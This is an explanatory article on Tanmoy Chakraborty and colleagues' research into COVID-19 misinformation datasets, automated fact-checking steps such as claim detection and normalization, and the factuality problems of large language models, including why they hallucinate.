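# Tanmoy Chakraborty's work on misinformation, fact-checking and the factuality of language models

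## Background and the COVID-19 fake-news dataset, 2020–2021

Tanmoy Chakraborty is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi (IIT Delhi) who works on social media and natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. According to his IEEE page, he finished a PhD at IIT Kharagpur in 2015 and then became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Maryland. From 2017 he taught at a separate institution, the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi (IIIT Delhi), before moving to IIT Delhi in September 2022. He founded the Laboratory for Computational Social Systems (LCS2), a group spread over several institutions that he leads with Md. Shad Akhtar. His ACM speaker profile lists the book *Data Science for Fake News* among his works. Some of his research concerns misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether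 or not anyone intends to deceive by it (disinformation is the deliberate kind). Almost all of this research is joint work. The later work focuses on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, and on hallucination, their fluent but false or unsupported output.

Researchers call the steps that human fact-checkers follow the fact-checking pipeline. The CONSTRAINT 2021 competition page gives this post as an example of fake news: "If you take Crocin thrice a day you are safe." Crocin is an Indian brand of paracetamol. A fact-checker first notices that the post asserts something true or false (claim detection) and decides that it could do enough harm to be worth checking (check-worthiness). The post doesn't say what one is safe from, so the fact-checker restates it as "Taking Crocin three times a day protects against COVID-19" (claim normalization). The fact-checker then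 finds evidence that paracetamol lowers fever and dulls pain but does nothing to stop an infection, rates the claim "false", and publishes an article explaining why.

A shared task is a research competition in which every team gets the same data and the same scoring rule. The usual score is F1. If 20 of 100 posts are fake and a program flags 25 posts, 15 of them correctly, its precision, the share of flagged posts that are fake, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of fake posts it flagged, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. The same calculation for the real posts gives 0.90. Weighted F1, the score used in most of the results below, averages the two F1 scores in proportion to class size, which gives 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.90, or 0.86. A weighted score can therefore be fairly high even when the program does poorly on the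 rarer class.

### Building the dataset

In *Fighting an Infodemic*, Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020) released 10,700 English posts about COVID-19, 5,600 labelled "real" and 5,100 labelled "fake". The paper has nine authors, from IIIT Sri City, IIIT Delhi, IIT Patna and the company Wipro, with Chakraborty listed last. To explain why the dataset was needed, they cited a rumour that alcohol cures COVID-19, which had led to many deaths in Iran, and the lack of a commonly accepted dataset for comparing programs that detect such rumours.

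For the fake half of the dataset, the group gathered posts from Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, along with items from fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact, Snopes and Boomlive, and checked them by hand against the original documents. For the real half, they collected tweets from 14 official or verified Twitter accounts, including those of the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Indian Council of Medical Research. A person read each tweet and marked it as real if it contained useful information about COVID-19, such as case numbers, dates, vaccine progress or government policy.

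The two labels were therefore based on different criteria. A text was "fake" if somebody had established that it was false, and "real" if an authority had posted it and a reader had found it useful. This was a sensible way to collect several thousand probably true statements in the little time available in 2020, but it excluded true statements by ordinary people from the real half.

Some of the entries labelled fake are odd too. The paper prints one from a fact-checking source, "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy due to COVID-19", which reads like a fact-checker's description of a hoax and is literally true. A program that learns to label this sentence fake may be learning how fact-checkers phrase their headlines.

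The group put 60% of the posts (6,420) into a training set, 20% (2,140) into a validation set for tuning, and the remaining 20% into a test set, with the same balance of real and fake posts in each. They do not describe separating the posts by account or date, so any stylistic habits of the 14 official accounts would appear in the test posts as much as in the training posts.

They also supplied four baselines, simple programs against which later work could be compared. After removing links, punctuation and very common words, they converted each post into numbers using tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its usual form, tf-idf gives a word that occurs *t* times in a post, and in *d* of the *N* posts overall, the weight *t* × log(*N*/*d*). A rare word like "Crocin" therefore counts for much more than "coronavirus", which appears in so many posts. The method ignores word order.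 A linear support vector machine (SVM) then learns one multiplier per word, adds up the results for a post, and labels the post by whether the total is above or below a threshold.

The SVM reached an F1 of 93.32% on the test set, compared with 91.96% for logistic regression, 86.96% for gradient boosting and 85.39% for a single decision tree. (The 93.46% in the abstract on the paper's listing page is the SVM's score on the validation set.) All the experiments took about a minute on an ordinary processor. The SVM classified about fourteen posts in fifteen correctly using only weighted word counts, without any facts about viruses or outside evidence. Either COVID-19 misinformation is very easy to spot from its vocabulary, or the vocabulary reflected some difference between the real and fake posts other than whether they were true.

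### The CONSTRAINT 2021 competition

CONSTRAINT, a workshop on hostile online posts at the 2021 AAAI artificial intelligence conference, used the dataset for a shared task. *Overview of CONSTRAINT 2021 Shared Tasks* (Patwa, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2021), on which Chakraborty is again the last of ten authors, reports that 166 teams took part and 114 beat the SVM. The winning team, g2tmn, scored 98.69%.

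Their system combined three copies of CT-BERT. BERT is a Google language model that represents each word using the words on both sides of it, and CT-BERT (COVID-Twitter-BERT) is a version trained further on tweets about the pandemic. The winners got 28 of the 2,140 test posts wrong, compared with 143 for the SVM. The team in fifteenth place, at 98.32%, made only eight more mistakes than the winners. Since each team could submit five runs and keep its best one, the order near the top of the table means very little.

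In *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, Wahle, Ashok and colleagues (2021) compared 15 models on five other COVID-19 datasets. They found that extra training on pandemic tweets, which had seemed key to winning, gave no general advantage. CT-BERT, which had this training, came first on one of the five datasets, a set of tweets. On a set of news items it scored 0.40, while BART, a general-purpose model, scored 0.83.

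The workshop also ran a competition on hostile posts in Hindi, with 8,192 posts and 44 teams. Teams had to detect hostile posts and identify the kinds of hostility in them (fake news, hate speech, offensive language or defamation), of which more than one could apply. The best score was about 97% for detecting hostility, against a baseline of 84%, and about 64% for identifying its kind, against a baseline of 54%. Fake news was the easiest kind to identify, with an average F1 of 63% across teams. Defamation was the hardest, at 32%, and the organisers attributed this to it having the fewest examples.

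The harmless posts here also came mostly from trusted outlets such as BBC Hindi, with only about 15% from unverified users. Recognising a news outlet's style helps a program separate hostile posts from harmless ones, but is much less help in telling hate speech from defamation. This may explain part of the drop from 97% to 64%, though sorting posts into four overlapping categories is harder anyway.

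### What the high scores measured

The organisers wrote that fake news detection was far from solved, even though many systems had scored about 98%. *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, by Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021), one of the competing groups, supported this view. They trained several models on the CONSTRAINT posts and tested them on tweets from a different COVID-19 collection, whose annotators had judged how far each tweet appeared to contain false information. Their best competition model, RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, scored 98.13% on the CONSTRAINT test set but 33.65% on the outside tweets. Among their models trained on all the training data, the highest outside score was 38.18%, from BERT-large trained with a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels.

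On the outside test set of 172 real and 28 fake tweets, RoBERTa-large's errors were almost all real tweets labelled as fake. Averaged over five runs, it caught 99% of the fake tweets but recognised only 20% of the real ones, about 35 out of 172. It labelled the other 137 or so as fake, so about five out of every six tweets it flagged were real. A rule that called every tweet real would catch no misinformation but would still get a weighted F1 of about 80% on this sample, because 86% of the tweets are real.

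Bang and colleagues then threw most of the training data away, and the outside score went up.

| Training posts used | F1 on the CONSTRAINT test set | F1 on the outside tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa-large as it comes) | 34.36% | 46.24% |
| All 6,420 | 98.13% | 33.65% |
| 64 picked at random | 89.09% | 45.45% |
| 64 most useful | 87.69% | 54.33% |

To find the 64 most useful posts, they trained a random part of the network's last layer on each post. They then compared that part's error on a target tweet with the error of the rest of the layer, which had not been trained on the post. If the trained part had the lower error, the post had helped. They added up these differences over a set of target tweets and kept the top 1% of posts. The targets included 60 labelled tweets from the outside collection, so the 54.33% is not a score on wholly unfamiliar data. It is still well below the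 80% scored by the rule that calls everything real. The model now recognised 58% of the real tweets, while the share of fake tweets it caught fell from 99% to 81%.

A model that learned from 64 randomly chosen posts scored 89% on the CONSTRAINT test set, a result that deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. It is hard to believe that a model could learn from so few examples which statements about a pandemic are true, but it could quite easily learn what a health agency's announcement looks like.

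Differences in style between the dataset's real and fake posts probably explain the whole pattern. Real posts average 32 words and fake ones 22. Frequent words in the real posts include "cases", "tests", "number", "total", "reported" and "confirmed", which are typical of daily bulletins, while those in the fake posts include "trump", "says", "video" and "virus". A model that learned to recognise bulletins and call everything else fake would score very well on the competition's test set, but it would also label most ordinary tweets as fake because they are not bulletins.

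For this dataset, the explanation is an inference. Bang and colleagues showed that the outside tweets fall in a different region of the model's internal representation from the CONSTRAINT posts. This is consistent with the explanation but does not show whether the difference comes from source, style or length. The two collections also define falsehood differently, and 28 fake tweets are too few to support a strong conclusion.

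In *Automated Evidence Collection for Fake News Detection*, Rawat and Kanojia (2021) tested a rough version of the evidence step in the fact-checking pipeline. They ran a web search for each CONSTRAINT post, kept the pages and sentences closest to it in meaning, and gave a classifier a summary of them along with the post. Their best F1 score was 98.93% without the evidence and 99.25% with it. Even that small gain is hard to interpret, because a search can turn up a finished fact-check. The evidence in the paper's worked example quotes PolitiFact, one of the sites that supplied the dataset's fake items. If the truth of a claim generally depends on facts outside the text, a classifier that does almost as well without those facts is probably relying on something else.

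Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model scores well by relying on a surface feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but not outside it. The closest thing to a direct test used a different dataset with the same design. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined ISOT, a popular set of 21,417 genuine Reuters articles and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. After Verma removed the topic labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles, a simple word-based classifier still reached an F1 of 0.98. Only 543 training articles were enough for 0.93. But when Verma tested the trained models on LIAR, a set of short political claims with PolitiFact ratings, they ranked true and false claims barely better than chance. A more powerful neural model did better than the simple one on ISOT, but its performance fell more when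 the topics changed. If the same holds for the CONSTRAINT data, the rise from 93% to 98.69% may reflect better use of the shortcut rather than better detection of false claims.

How badly such a classifier fails seems to depend on its training data. In *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling*, Yoo and KhudaBukhsh (2023) audited five COVID-19 datasets, not including this one, using a million YouTube comments written before the outbreak, when no COVID-19 misinformation could exist. A model trained on CoAID, a collection of health news, had an F1 of 91% for misinformation on its own test set but flagged 62% of the old comments. A model trained on another of the five flagged fewer than 2%. Bang and colleagues' result therefore suggests that some COVID-19 classifiers will fail badly outside their own data, but it can't support a general estimate of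 how badly they fail.

Two further experiments tested how well models trained on one dataset work on another. Suprem and Pu (2022), in *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, trained models on each of nine fake-news datasets and tested them on all nine. One dataset, labelled "cov_fn", is a set of COVID-19 tweets that may well be the CONSTRAINT data, although the training sets differ in size. The model trained on it scored 0.96 on its own test posts and between 0.20 and 0.67 on the other eight datasets. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for COVID-19 Information Service with Contrastive Adversarial Domain Mixup* (2022) applied models trained on older datasets to the CONSTRAINT posts. A model trained on PHEME, a set of Twitter rumours about news events, got a balanced accuracy (the average of the recall on each class) of 0.49, no better than guessing. One trained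 on LIAR got 0.72, so some signal does carry over between datasets.

The dataset is still in use. *A Large Language Model (LLM) Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (Arif, Fodeh-Jarad and colleagues, October 2026) compared seven language models on 3,360 real and 3,060 fake posts, the same class counts as the CONSTRAINT training set. The best model, GPT-2, scored 0.96 on a held-out fifth of those posts. Such a score was already unremarkable in 2021, and the held-out posts share any quirks of the rest of the collection.

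*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), a broader review, suggests that the problems begin with the data. Expert annotators read claims from 29 misinformation datasets and judged whether each claim could be assessed. At least half could not be assessed without a search for evidence. One example is "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator it refers to. The CONSTRAINT collection is not among the datasets whose quality the review graded.

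## Finding, selecting and restating claims, 2021–2025

A program that labels a whole post true or false has to identify the post's claim and judge whether it is true in a single step. From 2021, Chakraborty and colleagues also built programs that each do one step of the fact-checking pipeline. Megha Sundriyal, a co-author of all the main papers, wrote a doctoral thesis on this work at IIIT Delhi under Chakraborty and Akhtar, *Automated Multi-Step Fact-Checking on Social Media through Claim Detection, Simplification, and Verification* (2025). Sundriyal notes that a professional may need hours or days to check one claim. Because programs struggle with context and ambiguity, Sundriyal proposes using them to speed up fact-checkers' work while people make the final decision.

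*Leveraging Social Discourse to Measure Check-worthiness of Claims for Fact-checking* (Sundriyal, Akhtar and Chakraborty, 2023) includes a tweet that shows why finding, selecting and restating claims is hard. The tweet begins "#ozone is being used to destroy #COVID-19" and adds that "Vaccines for RNA viruses cause mutation". It then warns of a worse pandemic or death by injection, and ends "Right now, there's a known cure."

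The tweet makes claims, so it passes claim detection. Annotators marked three claim spans (the exact words that state each claim), about ozone, vaccines and the cure. They judged the first two worth checking and the third not. A fact-checker could then normalize the ozone claim as "Ozone destroys the coronavirus" or as "Ozone treatment cures COVID-19". Ozone gas can inactivate viruses on surfaces, but it damages the lungs and is not an established treatment for COVID-19, so the first version is partly true and the second is unsupported. The tweet's words about a known cure favour the second reading, but the annotators had judged that claim not worth checking.

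### Claim detection

In *LESA*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) defined a claim as a statement that something is the case, with or without evidence. They wanted one program that could find claims in any kind of online text. The five authors, with Chakraborty listed last, labelled 9,894 tweets about COVID-19 and added six existing datasets, which included blog comments, Wikipedia discussions, student essays and newspaper editorials.

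At least two linguists labelled each tweet. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The group also relabelled 962 tweets from an earlier competition and disagreed with the original labels on 111 of them. The earlier annotators had counted only verifiable factual claims, while the new guidelines also included opinions, sarcasm and implied claims. This broader definition should only have added claims, but 64 tweets lost the claim label and 47 gained it.

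LESA combines BERT with two modules that represent grammar. One uses parts of speech, such as noun or verb, in sequences of three, and the other uses the dependency tree, a record of which word modifies which. The group trained three versions of each module, one each on tweets, comments and edited prose. The program learns how much weight to give each version for each new text.

LESA, trained on all seven datasets together, averaged an F1 of 0.75 on the claim class, compared with 0.73 for BERT alone. Claim-class F1 is less informative for the tweets because 87% of them contain a claim. A rule that called every tweet a claim would score 0.93 on the tweet test set, where LESA scored 0.85. The same rule would score only 0.47 on macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for claims and non-claims. LESA averaged a macro-F1 of 0.61 across the datasets, compared with 0.60 for the best baseline.

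Numbers cause some of LESA's errors, such as missing a tweet that listed coronavirus cases across India. In other cases, it's hard to say whether LESA or the datasets' annotators were wrong. LESA marked "Skinny Puppy is headlining Festival Kinetik!" as a claim, along with a sentence from a student essay about fossil fuels being abundant and cheap. The annotators had labelled neither as a claim, though both state something as fact. The seven datasets don't share a definition of a claim, so no program could match the labels in all of them.

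### Claim spans

In *Empowering the Fact-checkers! Automatic Identification of Claim Spans on Twitter*, Sundriyal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) set the task of marking the exact words in a tweet that make a claim, rather than only detecting that the tweet contains one. They started from the LESA tweets but tightened the guidelines, because the old ones had allowed prayers such as "Dear God, Please put an end to the Coronavirus. Amen" to count as claims. Their dataset, CURT, has 7,555 tweets and 9,458 spans. Tweets average 27 tokens (words or similar units) and spans average 11. About a fifth of the tweets contain more than one span.

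The program gives each token one of three tags: B for the beginning of a span, I for inside one and O for outside. The group's model, DABERTa, adds handwritten descriptions of what claims look like to RoBERTa, such as text that mentions statistics or text that denies a possibly false claim. It compares each token of the tweet with each token of a description. In ordinary attention, the weights in such a comparison lie between 0 and 1, so a description can only add to the representation of a token. DABERTa instead uses the weight

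tanh(*q*·*k*/√*d*) × σ(−‖*q* − *k*‖₁/√*d*),

where *q* and *k* are the vectors for the two tokens, *d* is their length and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The tanh term can be negative, so a description can also subtract. A final layer, a conditional random field, picks the most plausible sequence of tags as a whole instead of tagging each token separately.

DABERTa reached a token-level F1 of 0.860, compared with 0.846 for RoBERTa with the same final layer. RoBERTa without that layer scored 0.802, so the standard final layer raised the score about three times as much as the new descriptions did.

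The group also tested whether spans help find evidence. They searched a collection of COVID-19 research papers with 50 tweets, then with only the spans from those tweets. Three evaluators judged 39% of the top five results relevant when the search used full tweets and 44% when it used spans, a modest gain on a small sample.

DABERTa often confused claims with premises, the reasons people give for them. It also failed on implied claims. In one tweet, the writer asks whether honey, ginger, garlic or turmeric can cure COVID-19 and answers "No, here's why." No phrase in the tweet states that these foods do not cure COVID-19, so a program that can only copy words from it could easily give a fact-checker the opposite of what the writer meant.

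*Overview of the CLAIMSCAN-2023* (Sundriyal, Akhtar and Chakraborty, 2023) describes a competition that used the LESA and CURT data. Forty teams registered for claim detection and six submitted results, while 28 registered for finding claim spans and four submitted results. The best detection system, a fine-tuned RoBERTa with no grammar modules, had a macro-F1 of 0.70. LESA had scored 0.67 when trained only on tweets, so its special design no longer offered an advantage on tweets. The best span score was 0.834, below DABERTa's from the year before.

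### Check-worthiness

Many claims aren't worth anyone's time. One of the examples in the 2023 check-worthiness paper is a person with a fever who claims to be immune to coronavirus. Sundriyal and colleagues took 5,920 claim spans from CURT and asked annotators six yes-or-no questions about each:

- Does it contain a factual claim that someone can verify?
- Does it seem false?
- Will it affect or interest the public?
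- Could it harm society?
- Should a professional fact-checker verify it?
- Should a government body know about it?

The annotators also gave an overall label, with a kappa of 0.73. They called 3,824 of the claims check-worthy but said that only 2,899 needed a professional, since a novice could check the simpler ones. A newsroom would want to know which claims are worth a fact-checker's time, and this dataset's "check-worthy" label is broader than that.

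The group's model, CheckMate, combines BERT with grammatical and emotional features. It assigns one of BERT's attention heads to each question and predicts the six answers along with the overall label. Its weighted F1 was 0.802, compared with 0.799 for XLNet, a language model similar to BERT. CheckMate got 716 of the 888 test claims right, and XLNet got 712.

CheckMate's answers to six questions may be a reason to prefer it, though its four-claim lead is not. A fact-checker can use answers such as "harmful" and "probably false" to sort a queue of claims in a way that a yes or no alone doesn't allow. CheckMate was the best system on three of the six questions, and its weighted F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.81 across all six.

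As a filter, CheckMate would pass 621 of the 888 claims to fact-checkers, including 110 that the annotators thought unimportant. It would leave out 62 that they thought worth checking. The errors the paper describes often involve background knowledge. For example, the model failed to identify "Coronas" in a tweet as the beer, and it made an error on a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine.

### Claim normalization

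*From Chaos to Clarity* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2023) introduced claim normalization, in which a program restates the claim in a post as a new sentence. The sentence has to be faithful to the post, make sense without it and be something a person can check. A new sentence is needed when the writer implied the claim, garbled it or spread it over several sentences, because copying words from the post can't fix those problems. Preslav Nakov works on misinformation at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

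Fact-checkers already write such sentences when they publish a verdict, so the group could collect examples without hiring annotators. The group matched posts to these sentences using Google's Fact-Check Explorer and ClaimReview, a standard format for labelling fact-checks on web pages. Many posts had disappeared or contained only images or video. The final dataset, CLAN, has 6,388 pairs in English. Posts average 45 tokens and normalized claims average 16. Each of the 453 test posts has two reference claims to compare with a program's answer.

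The fact-checkers' sentences aren't always faithful to the posts. One post in CLAN reports that aluminium from cooking foil can get into food, and that high levels of aluminium in the body "have been linked to" Alzheimer's disease. The reference is "Cooking in Aluminum foil causes Alzheimer's Disease," which is a much stronger claim and much easier to refute. A program trained on such pairs may learn to exaggerate too. The authors also acknowledge that no single standard exists, because each fact-checking organisation has its own editorial habits.

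#### How the prompting works

The group's method, CACN (Check-worthiness Aware Claim Normalization), uses GPT-3 without further training. The prompt contains an instruction, several solved examples and a request to work step by step. GPT-3 first identifies the post's central claim, then assesses whether the claim is self-contained and verifiable, how likely it is to be false, and whether it is worth checking. It then writes the normalized claim. The criteria for whether a claim is worth checking are close to the first five questions in the check-worthiness dataset.

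For the ozone tweet, GPT-3 might identify ozone as the central subject, note that the claim is testable, judge it likely to be false and harmful, and then write a sentence about ozone as a treatment. Because a language model predicts each word from the words before it, these written judgements can steer the final sentence towards the part of the post that matters to a fact-checker.

The comparison systems included GPT-3 with solved examples but no reasoning steps, and BART-large, a smaller model that the group trained on CLAN. Five people also rated all three systems' outputs for 50 posts, on a scale from 1 to 5.

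| System | ROUGE-1 F1 | METEOR | BERTScore | Relevance | Consistency with the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large, trained on CLAN | 36.12 | 31.07 | 86.92 | 3.66 | 3.82 |
| GPT-3, examples only | 35.52 | 33.25 | 88.87 | 4.03 | 4.26 |
| GPT-3 with CACN | 38.64 | 35.10 | 89.00 | 4.17 | 4.34 |

CACN came first on all of these measures. In the human ratings, however, most of its improvement over BART came from using GPT-3, and the reasoning steps added only about 0.1 points. When GPT-3 was given only examples, its outputs were often accurate but too long.

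In a separate test, the group searched Google for 35 posts and for the normalized claims that fact-checkers had written for them. Annotators judged 58% of the top five results relevant for the posts and 69% for the normalized claims. This supports the idea that a good restatement helps in finding evidence, but it doesn't show that CACN's restatements are good enough to help.

#### What the scores reward

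ROUGE-1 counts the words that an output shares with the reference. One reference in the test set is "Honey, Ginger, Black Pepper can cure Coronavirus." CACN's 19-word version describes a mixture of honey, ginger juice and pepper powder as a home remedy that "can eliminate the effect of COVID-19". It shares four words with the seven-word reference ("honey", "ginger", "pepper" and "can"), giving a precision of 4/19, a recall of 4/7 and an F1 of about 0.31. "Honey, ginger, black pepper cannot cure coronavirus" means the opposite of the reference but would get an F1 of 0.86, because six of its seven words match.

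BERTScore is meant to reduce this problem. It represents each word as a vector that depends on its context and pairs it with the most similar word in the other sentence, so "cure" and "eliminate" can match. CACN's honey claim still scored 78.47, the lowest of the three systems, although Sundriyal and colleagues judged it correct and the most relevant for fact-checking.

Another post in the test set claims that George Floyd and COVID-19 never existed. BART restated this as "George Floyd died of COVID-19", which is false and isn't what the post says. BART's version scored 90.33, and CACN's correct version scored 90.98. Because new misinformation can score within a point of a correct claim, average scores like those in the table can't establish that a system is safe to use without a person comparing its output with the post.

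### Twenty languages at CLEF-2025

CheckThat! is a series of fact-checking competitions at CLEF, a European conference on evaluating search and language systems. In 2025, the same three authors ran one on claim normalization, which they describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization* (2025). They combined CLAN with three other collections to get about 28,000 pairs in 20 languages. One of these, X-CLAIM, was built by Shubham Mittal, Sundriyal and Nakov, without Chakraborty, for finding claim spans in English and five Indian languages.

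Thirteen languages had training data and seven had only test posts. Eighteen teams submitted 1,226 valid runs. The organisers scored them with METEOR, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* over matched words. The original METEOR formula is 10*PR*/(*R* + 9*P*), so leaving out words from the reference lowers the score far more than adding extra ones. METEOR also matches word stems and synonyms, and lowers the score if the matched words are in a different order.

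| Language | Training pairs | Best score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11,374 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Spanish | 3,458 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Hindi | 1,081 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Punjabi | 445 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Marathi | 137 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Tamil | 102 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Telugu | 0 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Bengali | 0 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Dutch | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Korean | 0 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The best scores average 0.48 across the 13 languages with training data and 0.29 across the seven without. But languages with more training data didn't consistently score higher. Tamil had the fewest training pairs and the highest score, while Hindi had ten times as many and the lowest best score of the 13. Dutch did far worse than Telugu, although language models have much more Dutch text to learn from.

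Part of the gap may come from reuse. The system in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Pramov, Ma and Patel, 2025) first looks for a similar post in the existing data. If it finds one, it can reuse the claim a fact-checker has already written. Otherwise, GPT-4o mini writes a claim using a prompt based on CACN. The system ranked first in seven of the 13 languages with training data. In Thai it scored 0.59, compared with 0.32 for the next team. In the seven languages without training data, it ranked between third and fifth.

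This pattern suggests that many test posts repeat claims from the training posts, so a system can score well by recognising an old claim. Fact-checkers would find this ability useful because false claims come back. But a high score is weak evidence of how well a system restates a claim that nobody has checked before.

The scoring may also exaggerate the differences between languages. METEOR was designed around English, and its original version takes synonyms from an English dictionary. If the organisers used it unchanged, a correct Korean paraphrase would get little credit for words that don't exactly match the reference. Korean also attaches grammatical particles to its nouns, so the same noun may not count as a match if the particles differ.

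The dfkinit2b team came first in English and in all seven languages without training data. Anikina, Vykopal and colleagues (2025), in *dfkinit2b at CheckThat! 2025*, tried both prompting language models and training them further. Their final system generated claims in five ways, converted them into vectors and chose the one closest to the average, which favours the reading that most of the methods agree on. Wilder, Kadapala and colleagues (2025), in *UNH at CheckThat! 2025*, had a model revise its own answer and prompted it to make the claim self-contained, verifiable and consistent with the post. Their team came ninth in English.

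Larger models generally did better than smaller ones. UmuTeam, which trained the small model Flan-T5-Base, scored below the baseline in every language except Dutch. The leading teams in the languages without training data all used large language models. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Joining the steps

Sundriyal's thesis arranges this work into four steps: detection, simplification (by finding spans or by normalization), check-worthiness and verification. Simplification comes before check-worthiness because one post may contain several claims of very different importance, as the ozone tweet does.

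The first three steps produce a short list of clear claims, and verification judges whether each is true. The thesis proposes two verification methods. One, CrowdShield, bases its judgement on the replies to a post and on whether each reply supports, denies, questions or merely comments on it. This avoids a slow search for outside evidence and could give an early warning, but it depends on the people replying, who may all believe the same rumour.

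The other method, Q2FC, checks claims that contain numbers, which people can falsify by changing a single figure. It generates a question about each number, answers it from a chosen source of knowledge and compares the answer with the claim. For a claim that a tax law will raise taxes for 80% of families, the question would be what share of families will pay more. Unlike CrowdShield and the classifiers trained on the COVID-19 dataset, Q2FC tests the claim against information from outside the conversation.

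Because the steps are chained, a mistake in one also affects all the later ones. The thesis illustrates its pipeline with a post saying that a new tax law will raise taxes for "80% of middle-class families". The simplified version, "The new tax law will increase taxes for 80%", drops the group that the number refers to, and the pipeline labels it false. If the law did raise taxes for 80% of middle-class families but for a smaller share of everyone else, the verdict could be right about the simplified sentence and wrong about the post. A fact-checker would notice this only by going back to the original.

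## The 2024 perspective on false content from language models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, fact-checkers had to deal with false claims from chatbots as well as from people. Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues examined this problem in an October 2023 preprint, *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version in August 2024 as a perspective, an article that argues a position instead of reporting an experiment.

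The paper has 18 authors. Most work at universities, one works at Meta, and three work at the fact-checking organisations Full Fact, Newtral and Pagella Politica/Facta. They are listed alphabetically, and the preprint credits all of them with conceiving, preparing and finalising the manuscript. Chakraborty is the corresponding author, the contact for questions about the paper. None of this shows who wrote which part, so the argument is best attributed to the whole group.

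The published version, Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2024), *Factuality challenges in the era of large language models and opportunities for fact-checking*, gives more weight to fact-checking than the preprint. It adds the second half of the title and a passage in the abstract about language models doing well at tasks that support fact-checkers. It also has a table of eight challenges, with existing solutions and opportunities for each. Augenstein (2024) showed this table in a talk, *Detecting Factual Errors of Large Language Models*. The table adds outdated knowledge to the preprint's challenges and has no row for private conversations with chatbots. One opportunity it lists is judging check-worthiness before checking facts, a step Chakraborty and colleagues had already tried to automate.

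### Errors from well-meant models

In the preprint, the group distinguishes the errors models make in ordinary use from the falsehoods people use them to produce on purpose. The two problems are linked because false content online becomes training data. If somebody uses a model to fill a website with bad health advice, a developer may train a new model on that site, and the new model may repeat the advice to someone who asked an honest question.

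The group also distinguishes hallucinations that are unfaithful to the model's source text from those that are false about the world. If a model has to restate a post claiming that garlic cures COVID-19, "Garlic cures COVID-19" is faithful to the post but false, while "Garlic does not cure COVID-19" is true but unfaithful. Claim normalization requires the first sentence, but a chatbot answering a health question should give the second. A model's hallucination rate therefore means little unless one knows which kind of hallucination was counted.

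#### Why the errors are hard to notice

Chatbots often give no sources, or give sources that don't support what they say. According to the preprint, nearly half the sentences from AI search engines lacked citations. This slightly misstates the 2023 study behind it, whose abstract Atanasova (2024) reproduced in the lecture *Facts Unveiled*. In that study, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and some of the rest had citations that supported them only in part or not at all. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) cites later work in which models with web search still often answered without opening any page, or opened many and cited few.

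The writing also gives readers few warning signs. The group calls chatbots "authoritative liars" because they tend to sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. Their fluency makes this worse, since people tend to find fluent statements more believable, even when they know something that contradicts those statements. There is also a halo effect, in which someone who gets good answers on one topic trusts the chatbot on all topics. The preprint's example is a chatbot trained before 2019, which had no training data on COVID-19 but might still answer questions about it.

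Private conversations are a more basic problem for fact-checking. When a false post spreads, a fact-checker can notice it and publish a correction. A chatbot's false answer may reach only one person, who acts on it without anyone else seeing it. WhatsApp has tiplines through which users can send suspicious claims to fact-checkers, but the group feared that generated content would overwhelm them. The programs that Chakraborty and colleagues built to find and restate claims can't help either, because they all need a post as input.

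Finally, it is hard to measure how often models get facts wrong. A model may have seen the test questions during training, and automatic scores correlated only weakly (around 0.20 to 0.25) with human judgements of factuality.

#### A later explanation

The preprint describes these errors in more detail than it explains them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offered a statistical explanation. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The team asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

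Their argument compares writing a true statement with a simpler task, telling true statements from plausible false ones. They show that a model which is bad at the simpler task must also write falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, |*E*| is the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures miscalibration, which is usually small after the first stage of training. The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and its misclassification rate is about 1/2. The bound is then roughly 1 − 1/364, so a model that names a date will almost always be wrong.

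A model could avoid this by answering "I don't know", but nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for that answer. On those nine, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for "I don't know". The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, so the model does better by abstaining.

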